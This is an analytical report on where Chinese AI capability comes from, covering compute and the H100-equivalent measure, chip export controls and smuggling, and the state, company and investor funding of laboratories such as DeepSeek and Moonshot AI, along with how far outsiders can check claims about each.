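# Sources of AI capability in China and how claims about them can be checked

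## What goes into an AI model, and the terms used to measure it

Chinese companies build AI models that trail the best American ones by months, using far fewer advanced chips. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run their trained parameters, the billions of numbers that make up a model. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, put the best open-weight models four months behind the best closed ones in June 2026. At about the same time, Epoch AI ranked Kimi K2.6, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, as the strongest open model on its capability index. The United States has required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of making up for having fewer chips by training on the outputs of American models, while the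 laboratories point to efficient engineering. This report examines where the capability comes from and how far anyone outside the companies can check.

### Inputs that partly replace one another

Five inputs go into a capable model: computing power (compute, for short), research ideas, data, people and electricity. Compute gets most of the attention because it comes from chips, which are physical objects that a government can count and withhold. TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Ideas spread more easily, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. Data includes ordinary text and code as well as text written by other models. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, can spare a laboratory some of the work that went into the stronger model.

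More of one input can make up for less of another, so losing some chips does not mean losing an equal amount of capability. Better methods can make up for less hardware. For example, halving the number of bits a chip uses for each number roughly doubles its speed, and over about a decade AI developers learned to use 8 or 4 bits instead of 32, while chip designers built hardware to match. Most of the easy gains from this were gone by 2025. More electricity can make up for older chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, released the B200 in 2024, and it does about three times as much computation per watt as the company's A100 from 2020. A firm with cheap power and enough A100s can therefore do the same work with about three times the electricity. Using more chips can also make up for weaker ones. Epoch AI describes how Huawei, China's leading designer of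 AI chips, joins 384 of its weaker chips into one system, while Nvidia's usual rack holds 72.

Researchers develop new ideas through experiments, which run on chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs, and that other laboratories show the same pattern. A laboratory short of chips can use ideas that others have published, but it tests fewer of its own.

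### Training a model and running it

A laboratory makes a model in two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next piece of text across trillions of words, and a program adjusts its parameters after every batch to make the predictions a little better. Post-training then shapes how the model reasons, uses tools and talks to people. In much of this stage, the model writes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the training shifts the parameters towards the attempts that scored well. Inference, the third use of compute, is running the finished model to answer users, and it continues for as long as people use the model.

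Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. The largest run publicly known by mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can perform at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* page. At that speed, 100,000 H100s would need 29 days for a run of Grok 4's size. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and their utilisation is the share of their capacity that does useful work. At 40 per cent utilisation, the run would take 73 days.

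The main limit on a chip's speed depends on the job. In pretraining, all the text is available in advance, so the chip can process an enormous batch at once, loading the parameters from memory and reusing them across the batch. The limit is then usually how fast the chip can do arithmetic and how fast thousands of chips can exchange results over the network.

Inference has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model reads the user's prompt. The whole prompt is available at once, so the speed of this stage also depends mainly on arithmetic. In the second, decode, the model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the one before it. Suppose a model uses 70 billion parameters for every token and stores each in one byte. The chip must then read 70 billion bytes from memory to write each token. An H100 reads 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so this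 takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic, at roughly two operations per parameter, takes about 0.07 milliseconds. With one user, the processor therefore spends more than 99 per cent of the time waiting for data.

Companies reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that one reading of the parameters produces a token for each of them. The savings are limited because the chip must also read a separate store of intermediate results for every conversation, and each person in a larger group gets a slower answer. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) models this trade-off between cost and speed using arithmetic, memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory), network bandwidth and latency (the delay on each message between chips). Attempt-and-score post-training has some of the same problem, since the model has to write all those attempts.

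Hardware designers take this difference into account. Huawei planned two versions of its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, with the same processor but different memory. The version for prefill reads memory at 1.6 trillion bytes a second. The other, due late in the year, reaches 4 trillion with high-bandwidth memory, a costly type that is stacked beside the processor and is scarce in China.

### The H100-equivalent

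Chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips alone is a poor measure of computing power. Analysts therefore convert chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the source of many figures in this debate, divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. Epoch AI chose 8-bit arithmetic because the major laboratories now use it widely for both inference and training, and the H100 because it was the most common AI chip of its day.

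Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the Siyuan 590, a chip from the Beijing designer Cambricon, at 512 trillion 8-bit operations a second. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each Siyuan 590 counts as 0.26 H100e, and 100,000 of them count as 26,000 H100e. The weak point in this estimate is the 512 figure, which comes from a press article. Other reports give the chip 345 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The H100 runs at half its 8-bit speed in that format, so on this figure the same 100,000 chips would count as 35,000 H100e.

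A bigger weakness of the definition is that it counts arithmetic and ignores memory. Nvidia's H20 shows how much that can matter. Nvidia designed the chip for Chinese customers after Washington tightened its limits on arithmetic power in October 2023, reducing its arithmetic power but giving it fast memory. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) lists 296 trillion operations a second and a memory bandwidth of 4 trillion bytes a second. The table compares the H20 with the H100 and Huawei's two chips, using the makers' ratings.

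| Chip | Peak 8-bit operations per second | H100e | Memory bandwidth (bytes per second) | Bandwidth relative to H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 trillion | 1.00 | 3.35 trillion | 1.00 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 trillion | 0.15 | 4.0 trillion | 1.19 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (prefill version) | about 1,000 trillion | 0.5 | 1.6 trillion | 0.48 |
| Huawei Ascend 950 (high-bandwidth version) | about 1,000 trillion | 0.5 | 4.0 trillion | 1.19 |

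The H20 is a poor chip for pretraining but should be slightly faster than the H100 at decode. Before the H20 went on sale, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that one of Nvidia's three new chips for China would run language models over 20 per cent faster than the H100. The description fits the H20, and the gain is about what one would expect from its memory.

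Estimates of China's chip stock depend heavily on the measure used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before the US stopped the sales in April 2025. Those chips come to 224,000 H100-equivalents, but by memory bandwidth alone they match nearly 1.8 million H100s. The lower figure is the better guide to whether China could pretrain a very large model. A figure well above that is better for judging how many users it could serve, though it should be below 1.8 million because prefill still needs arithmetic.

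The measure can also overstate a chip's real performance. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so its chips probably deliver a smaller share of their rated speed, which the rating does not reflect. People also apply the term in different ways. Epoch AI's report on Huawei weights operations by the number of bits in each, while its sales database counts 8-bit operations. The two methods usually give similar results, but they can differ when a chip's ratings do not scale neatly with the number of bits.

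In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative, the Inference Performance Index, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. The index's first result, listed on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, is that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The H100-equivalent is still the common unit, mostly because chipmakers or analysts publish a peak speed for nearly every chip. It is most useful as a rough measure of training power and least useful for estimating how many people a country's chips can serve.

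### Owned, accessible and used

"How much compute China has" can mean at least three things: how much Chinese companies own, how much they can use, or how much a particular laboratory used for a particular model. Public debate often treats these as one question.

Ownership is the easiest to estimate, since chip makers report sales. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimated that Chinese owners held just over 5 per cent of the computing power of the leading AI chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips. It also leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* database counts rented chips under the cloud company that owns them.

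A count of the compute Chinese companies can use has to add both of these back. ChinaTalk did so and arrived at about an eighth of the world's compute, with a wide margin of error. The two shares differ partly because of method, but mostly because they count different things. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 survey of large AI systems, notes that a machine's location does not show who uses it, since many of the machines are open to customers elsewhere through cloud services.

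Some chips that have been sold are not yet running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six.

The third question is the hardest to answer, and it is the one that matters for judging a laboratory's account of its own model. A national total is of little help. Companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba use AI chips for video feeds, shops and cloud services as well as for research. Even inside a laboratory, a large part of the compute goes to serving users. In 2025, OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between research and inference. When laboratories publish a figure, it is usually for the final training run, and it omits the earlier experiments and failed runs. Epoch AI's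 database of compute users covers five developers, all owned by American companies. Its estimate for OpenAI, 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, starts from the electrical capacity that OpenAI disclosed.

Arguments go wrong when they use evidence about one of these questions to answer another. Proof that smugglers brought 10,000 chips into China would not show that any particular model was trained on them. Similarly, a laboratory that owns only legal chips may have rented better ones in another country.

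### Claims, evidence and interests

All these numbers reach the public as claims, with some evidence behind them and often a motive. For example, part of the evidence for the higher speed reported for Cambricon's chip is a photograph of a slide, reportedly from a keynote by the company's co-founder. Cambricon sells the chip, which is a reason to want a second source. Epoch AI uses the lower figure.

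Sources with a stake in a claim can still be trustworthy. Nvidia wants to look successful, but it reports revenue to investors under laws that punish misstatement, so its sales figures are among the most reliable in the field. In its 2025 annual report, Cambricon, which is listed in Shanghai, reported selling 117,436 units across all its products. Without such disclosures, even careful estimates can be far off. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated, largely from two large data centres, that Amazon had 2.5 million of its own Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon gave the number as 1.4 million. Smugglers don't disclose their sales, so estimates of smuggled chips are unlikely to be corrected this way.

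People on all sides have an interest in the claims they make. An American laboratory that accuses a Chinese one of copying is its competitor, and a Chinese laboratory that credits its own ingenuity has a reputation to protect. The ChinaTalk article uses the uncertainty of the estimate to argue that Washington should make cloud companies identify their customers. The policy may be sound, but because the argument relies on the uncertainty, there is reason to check whether it is as large as the article suggests.

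Finally, several sources can repeat the same estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) used data from Epoch AI to chart the growth of AI computing clusters by country. It warned that its Chinese figures are a lower bound because they include only verified systems and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. ChinaTalk also takes its conversion method and its counts of Huawei's main chips from Epoch AI, so a mistake in those counts would affect ChinaTalk's total.

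## How the state, companies and laboratories share the work

Commentators often call Chinese AI "state-led", which can mean that the state owns the companies, pays for their work, plans it, buys the results or decides what the companies may do. Founders control most of the independent laboratories, large companies pay for most of the building, and state money matters most in chips. The state can prohibit activities by any of these laboratories and companies.

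### Plans, and the officials who carry them out

In 2017 Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Luong (2024) told a US congressional commission that the plan called on both state and non-state bodies. The "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 is mostly about use, and in it the State Council, China's cabinet, aims for more than 90 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2030. According to *China's AI Policies*, a draft comparison with American policy, the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 continues this approach, with the state directing investment in infrastructure and research and channelling money through state-owned companies. These plans are evidence of what Beijing wants, but Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans often mistake such documents for achievements.

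Central officials rarely pick the companies themselves. Much of the state's money moves through guidance funds, which officials set up to draw private capital into favoured industries. Wang, in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, describes how this works for a national venture fund launched in 2025. A national company puts money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds that private investors usually run. Each step adds conditions. Local officials change posts every three to five years and want results before they move, and many require a company to invest in their area in return. More than 80 per cent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a clause that makes the company buy back an investor's stake if it misses a target, such as a date for listing its shares. Money that Beijing provides with a horizon of 15 to 20 years can therefore reach a company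 with a horizon of only three to five years.

Reported totals can overstate the size of these funds. Guidance funds have amassed 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) over two decades, but Wang notes that this figure counts commitments, including some for ordinary infrastructure. The 2025 venture fund has 100 billion yuan ($14 billion), and officials hope it will attract a trillion yuan from others. In the published debate *Will China win the AI race?* (Starrs and Slabaugh, 2025), Slabaugh put the fund's worth at $138 billion, which is roughly the hoped-for total and ten times what the fund has.

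The state also acts as a customer when local governments help build computing centres. More than 30 cities were developing such centres by late 2025, according to *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025). New guidelines required any data centre with government support to use only Chinese chips, and to replace foreign ones in projects already under way. This gives Huawei and its Chinese rivals guaranteed buyers, but the chips may not be used well. Wang reports that many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity.

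### Who owns the laboratories

Five large companies build models but also run much bigger businesses: ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and Huawei. The independent laboratories do little except build models. *Built and Owned* (2026), by WireScreen, a company that sells ownership data, traces their shareholders through Chinese corporate filings as of August 2026.

| Laboratory | Who controls it | Government stake | Shares |
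|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | 0.28% | Private |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1%, all indirect | Private |
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, with under a quarter of the shares but most of the votes | None given | Listed in Hong Kong, January 2026 |

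Moonshot's figure counts only indirect stakes, because none of the company's 13 direct shareholders is a government body. WireScreen traced each shareholder back to its own investors and multiplied the stakes at each layer, so a city that owns a fifth of a fund that owns a tenth of a laboratory has a 2 per cent stake. It found 18 government bodies, and the largest investor among them is the national pension fund, with 7.4 per cent. The money is public, but an investor two or three layers down normally has no vote at Moonshot itself.

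The filings also don't show who owns a mainland company's foreign parent. Several of these groups have had a parent registered abroad, usually in the Cayman Islands, whose shareholder list is private unless the parent lists on a stock exchange. Of the groups WireScreen examined, only MiniMax has a foreign parent with a public shareholder register.

Other technology companies are more visible backers than the state. Tencent has invested in all four laboratories and in a fifth, StepFun, and Alibaba has invested in three of the five. Both sell models that compete with those of the laboratories they fund.

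A company's ownership is a poor guide to what the state will let it do. In 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for anticompetitive behaviour, and they later forced the ride-hailing company DiDi to give up its New York listing. More recently they have pressed companies to drop their foreign parent companies, which StepFun did in April 2026, and Beijing has limited purchases of Nvidia chips. Foreign investors' share of the value of Chinese venture deals fell from 54.8 per cent in 2018 to about 20 per cent in 2023, partly because of American restrictions too. Wang writes that state-owned capital made up 82 per cent of new money going into Chinese venture funds by 2024, so the state became the main investor partly because others had left.

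### Who pays

Data centres and the chips in them are the largest expense. Rhodium Group's *Examining China’s AI Financing*, published in September 2026, forecasts that Chinese firms will spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure, compared with roughly $800 billion in the United States. Companies pay for most of this with earnings from shopping, games and advertising, along with bank loans and share sales. According to their published accounts, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan left after operating costs and investment in 2025, but were 16 billion yuan short in the first half of 2026. Alibaba has since raised about $10.2 billion by selling shares, according to Bamboo Works' *China’s AI advances mask widening gap in private capital investment*.

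The forecast is weaker evidence than the accounts because it rests on companies' spending plans. ByteDance, which contributes the most to this year's increase, is also one of the hardest companies to check because it is unlisted and is not among the 13 firms that Rhodium surveyed.

State money is concentrated in chips and servers. In 2026 state funds and related institutions provided about 25 per cent of direct investment in Chinese AI, according to ifeng's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), a Chinese news summary of Rhodium's findings. In chips and servers, state-backed investors provided 47 per cent and banks, mostly state-owned, another 14. TVN24's *Chińskiej AI przybywa klientów ale to Amerykanie pokazują jak tą technologię komercjalizować*, a Polish broadcaster's report, overstates this by saying that the state provides most of the capital for AI infrastructure. The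 combined 61 per cent covers only chips and servers, and does not show who pays for Alibaba's data centres.

The national funds show the same tilt in their size. The government's chip fund, which backed the chipmaker SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, has raised 687 billion yuan over three rounds since 2014. The national AI fund, which Beijing created in January 2025, has 60 billion yuan. Private customers now support the memory makers too. *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham 2026) reports that ByteDance signed a $7 billion supply agreement with CXMT, China's leading producer of working memory, and that Tencent also has a long-term deal with CXMT. CXMT's shares rose nearly 500 per cent on their first day of trading in 2026.

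The laboratories have turned to investors. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax together raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, through private rounds and share listings. Moonshot's valuation rose from about $4 billion to $50 billion over roughly the same months. Funding comparisons therefore go out of date quickly. *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026) puts private AI investment in 2025 at $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, a ratio of 23 to 1. US spending on infrastructure, which large firms fund partly from their own earnings, is five or six times China's.

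### What the models earn

China's six leading AI firms together have about 10 per cent as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to an October 2026 report by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho on Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. Zhang's summary for a Chinese financial news site, *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, puts annual revenue at about $4 billion for ByteDance, $2.4 billion for Alibaba, $1.8 billion for Z.ai, $1 billion each for Moonshot and DeepSeek, and $0.8 billion for MiniMax. It gives about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI.

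Rhodium reached nearly the same ratio, but this is weak confirmation because its figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic are identical to Epoch AI's and probably come from the same disclosures and press reports. Where the two sets of figures differ, the gap is large, and Rhodium's $0.5 billion for DeepSeek is half of Epoch AI's figure. The $2.4 billion for Alibaba mostly counts sales of access to models. Alibaba's wider category of AI-related products brought in $1.82 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $7.3 billion at an annual rate. Using that number would raise the six firms' share to about 15 per cent, but a fair comparison would then have to include American cloud companies' AI income.

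Epoch AI sorts AI companies' income into five streams: consumer apps, paid access to models, custom systems for companies and governments, licence fees, and indirect income through cloud services and advertising. Consumer apps have many users, but few of them pay. MiniMax's apps averaged 27.6 million monthly users in the first nine months of 2025, of whom 1.77 million paid. Its gross margin was 4.7 per cent on those apps and 69.4 per cent on sales to developers and businesses.

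Z.ai was the firm that came closest to depending on official customers. In 2025 it made 73.7 per cent of its revenue from systems installed privately for clients, including government bodies, state-owned firms and banks. By the first half of 2026 that share had fallen to 13.5 per cent, because the company had moved towards standard cloud products that cost less to deliver and maintain. State orders may have helped Z.ai get started, but they now account for little of its growth.

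ByteDance and Alibaba can earn from AI without charging much for it. Alibaba sells computing power for other people's AI products. ByteDance's video model makes short dramas cheap to produce, and the producers then buy advertising on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. A laboratory with neither a cloud nor an advertising business has to earn its money from the model itself.

### Why laboratories give their models away

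That makes the habit of releasing open weights look strange. On 26 August 2026 Z.ai released the weights of GLM 5.3 Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among providers. Twelve competitors were selling it a day later, and 26 were by 15 September, eight of them at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the model's traffic on OpenRouter fell from 88 to 22 per cent in 20 days. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek receives about 8 per cent of what customers spend on its models.

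Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, told students in Hong Kong that open models lower costs and suit countries short of talent and money, according to the South China Morning Post. Eddie Wu, its chief executive, has said open models help the business by increasing demand for cloud computing. Smaller laboratories use free models to find customers and then charge some of them for hosting, projects or private installations, as Bamboo Works' *Where China’s AI models really make money* describes.

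Reputation matters more to a young company than to Alibaba, and releasing open weights can help build it. A developer abroad who would not buy a subscription from an unknown Beijing company can try its model for free and judge it without relying on the company's claims. In March 2026, Chinese open-weight models made up about 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, ahead of American ones.

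A laboratory short of chips may also benefit when another company hosts its model, because that company supplies the computing power for inference. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek puts more than 70 per cent of its own computing power into training. DeepSeek gives up most of the revenue from its models, but it does not have to serve most of their users.

Open models also suit the government's aims, because cheap models can spread through factories, logistics and robotics. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for the US congressional commission on China, examines this spread but leaves open whether Chinese firms chose openness as a strategy or adapted to necessity. Their recent conduct looks commercial. Alibaba has kept its largest model closed since September 2025, and it and Z.ai have held back other new models to sell access through their clouds, according to Hwang. Moonshot released the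 weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026 under a licence that requires a separate agreement from any company that sells access to hosted models and has total revenue above $20 million a year. This requirement may be hard to enforce, because it is uncertain whether copyright protects model weights.

### DeepSeek and Huawei

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek, now a symbol of national success, in 2023 and funded it with profits from High-Flyer, his hedge fund. He took no outside money until June 2026, when he raised about $7.4 billion, including some $3 billion of his own. Most investors had to join a partnership that he manages, which gives them no votes and bars them from selling for five years. The national AI fund had at one point planned to lead the round but invested about $150 million, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. At a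 valuation of just over $50 billion, that buys slightly under 0.3 per cent of the company, which agrees with the 0.28 per cent in WireScreen's records. The fund was the only outside investor to keep its voting rights, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*.

DeepSeek raised a second round of nearly $16 billion in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. WireScreen's figures predate that round, so the government's stake may now be much larger.

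DeepSeek also serves state policy by helping Huawei and other Chinese chip companies get their products to run large models, a link that does not appear in shareholder records. Officials may have encouraged this, but DeepSeek would have reason to do it anyway because it cannot freely buy Nvidia's best chips. Outsiders have no good way to tell how much each motive mattered.

Huawei is harder to classify. It is unlisted and says that its employees own it. It sells Ascend chips to DeepSeek while training its own Pangu models, so it competes with its customers. The rule that state-supported data centres must use Chinese chips helps its sales. Its models also advertise its chips, which affects the evidence available to outsiders. To judge whether another Chinese company could have trained a large model on domestic chips, Cunningham had to assume a utilisation rate, and took 30 per cent from a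 Pangu training run that Huawei itself had reported.

### A national programme or a crowd of rivals

Slabaugh argues that state planning aligns Chinese research, infrastructure and industry better than the fragmented Western system does. This fits chips fairly well, since the government funds the makers, requires some buyers to use their products and restricts the foreign alternative. It fits models badly, because by mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, called the competition among them a waste of computing power. If the government had been in full control, it would have pooled its scarce chips in one or two laboratories. Xi Jinping has since called for an end to disorderly price competition, with little effect so far.

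The little public information about who gets Chinese chips points the same way. In a leaked transcript of a meeting with investors, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had an allocation of roughly 16,000 Huawei chips. Meituan, a food-delivery company, says it trained a model on more than 50,000 Chinese chips, though Cunningham thinks they were an older and weaker type. Neither number has independent confirmation. If both are right, DeepSeek did not have top priority for Chinese chips, despite being a national symbol.

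Wang thinks the system wastes capital at the level of companies but still builds industries quickly, as it did with electric cars. She also thinks the supply of funding is not what limits Chinese AI. Logan Wright, who co-wrote Rhodium's report, expects financing to be "probably more decisive" than chips in the long run. They differ partly because Wang is discussing venture funding for young companies, while Wright is discussing the cost of building at scale. Liang's remark that "we simply can't afford to train the largest models" supports Wright, although Liang raised about $23 billion in 2026 and has reason to stress how much he needs. Wright also doubts that the government will want to fund the leading laboratories directly, but DeepSeek's October round is the first substantial evidence against that view.

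## Foreign chips inside China: purchase and smuggling

A Chinese laboratory's access to foreign chips in China depends on government policy as well as its budget. The US government decides which chips Nvidia and AMD may export to China, and since 2025 the Chinese government has limited how many of those it lets in. Other chips enter China without an American licence.

Under American rules, a purchase is lawful if the chip falls below the performance limits set by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), or if BIS has licensed the sale. Smuggling means bringing in a chip without a required licence. It usually starts with diversion, in which someone buys chips for a permitted destination, such as a data centre in Malaysia, and sends them on to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of the smuggling trade, notes that selling controlled chips inside China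 is not itself illegal. Dealers there can advertise, so reporters can find them. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips.

### The rules and the chips built to fit them

Each time BIS tightened its limits before 2025, Nvidia designed a chip for China that stayed just inside them. The table shows the sequence, with ChinaTalk's estimates of what Chinese customers bought lawfully.

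| Date | American rule | Chip sold to China | Units | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before October 2022 | No performance limit | Nvidia A100 | 198,000 | 62,400 |
| Before October 2022 | No performance limit | AMD MI250X | 3,000 | 600 |
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and network speed | Nvidia A800 | 121,000 | 38,200 |
| October 2022 | Limits on arithmetic and network speed | Nvidia H800 | 116,000 | 116,400 |
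| October 2023 | Much lower limit on arithmetic | Nvidia H20 | 1,495,000 | 223,700 |
| October 2023 | Much lower limit on arithmetic | AMD MI308X | 32,500 | 21,500 |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | No replacement | – | – |
| December 2025 | Case-by-case licences for stronger chips | Nvidia H200 | Not in total | Not in total |

Chinese firms' lawful purchases total about 463,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), with a 90% interval of 395,000 to 570,000. To meet the October 2022 limits, Nvidia slowed the connections between its chips but barely reduced their computing speed, so each H800 counts as a full H100e. H800s bought in the year before BIS restricted the chip make up a quarter of the lawful total.

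These are some of the more reliable numbers on Chinese compute. They rest on company accounts, and Nvidia made the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nobody has to estimate China's share of their sales. The A100 was sold worldwide, and uncertainty about China's share of it accounts for most of the interval. The smaller entry for AMD's MI308X looks wrong. The chip was AMD's counterpart to the H20, yet ChinaTalk's figures count each MI308X as 0.66 H100e and each H20 as only 0.15. Counting the AMD chips at the H20's rate would bring them to about 5,000 H100e and lower the overall total by less than 4 per cent.

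The April 2025 US licence requirement stopped H20 sales to China. Washington lifted it in July, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports, and sales did not resume. China also requires state-supported data centres to use domestic chips, which further limits purchases of foreign ones. By the end of 2025, US permission to sell a chip no longer meant that it would reach a Chinese data centre.

### The H200 stalemate

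In December 2025, after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 has faster memory than the H100 and the same arithmetic speed, which is nearly seven times that of the H20. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing each application individually. The change also applied to AMD's MI325X.

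Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions on these sales. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half of what the seller shipped to American customers for use in the United States, and exports could not take production capacity away from those customers. Buyers had to screen their own customers and users. A third party had to test the chips in the United States. Most of these chips come from Taiwan, so they must pass through American customs to be tested. A 25 per cent tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips took effect there on 15 January, according to LexBlog, a legal commentary site.

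Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. The first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came only in August 2026 because each shipment also needed Beijing's permission. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips and that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* (Tom's Hardware) reports that those chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

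Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, an account of the Chinese debate, explains why a country short of computing power would turn good chips away. Chinese firms expect that Washington could interrupt the supply again, as it did with the H20 only months before, and many Chinese commentators do not want the country's AI industry to depend on a supplier that a foreign government can cut off. Beijing also wants its technology companies to buy domestic processors, and a large supply of H200s would weaken their reason to do so. Letting in a few thousand at a time probably serves both aims, since the largest firms get some strong chips and still need Huawei.

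### What had arrived by late 2026

On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) said the announcement raised doubts about the whole licensing arrangement. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Kress gave no reason for stopping, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026), and Nvidia's forecast for the next quarter assumes no revenue from data-centre processors in China. The US administration had declined to approve sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, and on 16 November it moved to restrict chip sales to overseas data centres that rent computing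 power to Chinese companies.

Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, and that several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Both numbers can be checked against Nvidia's $2.4 billion revenue figure. Epoch AI's list of smuggling cases implies a price of about $25,000 for an H100. If an H200 costs about the same, $2.4 billion buys 96,000 of them. That fits the reported deliveries to the mainland, which would total 100,000 even if all ten approved companies had received 10,000 chips each. A stock of 600,000 would have cost about $15 billion, which does not fit unless Nvidia recorded most of those sales in other quarters or has not recorded them yet. A fair estimate is that between 30,000 and 100,000 H200s had reached the mainland by mid-November. The number in Hong Kong is much less certain.

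In one forecast from early 2026, lawfully imported H200s made up about 60 per cent of the computing power China would acquire that year. Huawei chips made in China accounted for about 25 per cent, and smuggled chips and Huawei chips made abroad through proxies for the rest. By ChinaTalk's counts, Huawei has sold about 700,000 H100e since early 2024, or some 350,000 a year. If Huawei only kept up that pace in 2026, the forecast implied about 840,000 H200s. Actual deliveries to the mainland are far lower, at less than a third of Huawei's average annual sales.

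The forecast was much closer on what the American side would supply, if the 600,000 figure is right. It underestimated Beijing's willingness to leave the chips idle. The chips are hard to classify in any count of Chinese compute. American export rules require a licence for Hong Kong just as they do for the mainland, so Washington treats these chips as already exported to China, but they aren't used to train anything while in storage. If Beijing let them all in, the lawful foreign compute in the table would more than double.

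### How smugglers get chips into China

Prosecutors and reporters describe a similar arrangement in most of the larger cases. A company outside China orders servers and says it will use them itself. Brokers then find buyers in China, and the servers travel on with papers that hide their destination. Every diversion case known to Epoch AI involved such middlemen.

The trade has grown from small lots to very large ones. In 2024 one vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI lists twelve alleged diversions in 2024 and 2025, totalling about 157,000 chips with the computing power of about 282,000 H100s. Two of them, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 per cent of that computing power. Some of the smaller cases are better established, such as Hao Global, where a plea deal covers 1,776 H100s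 that are believed to have reached China. Estimates of the total, including undetected diversions, vary several-fold.

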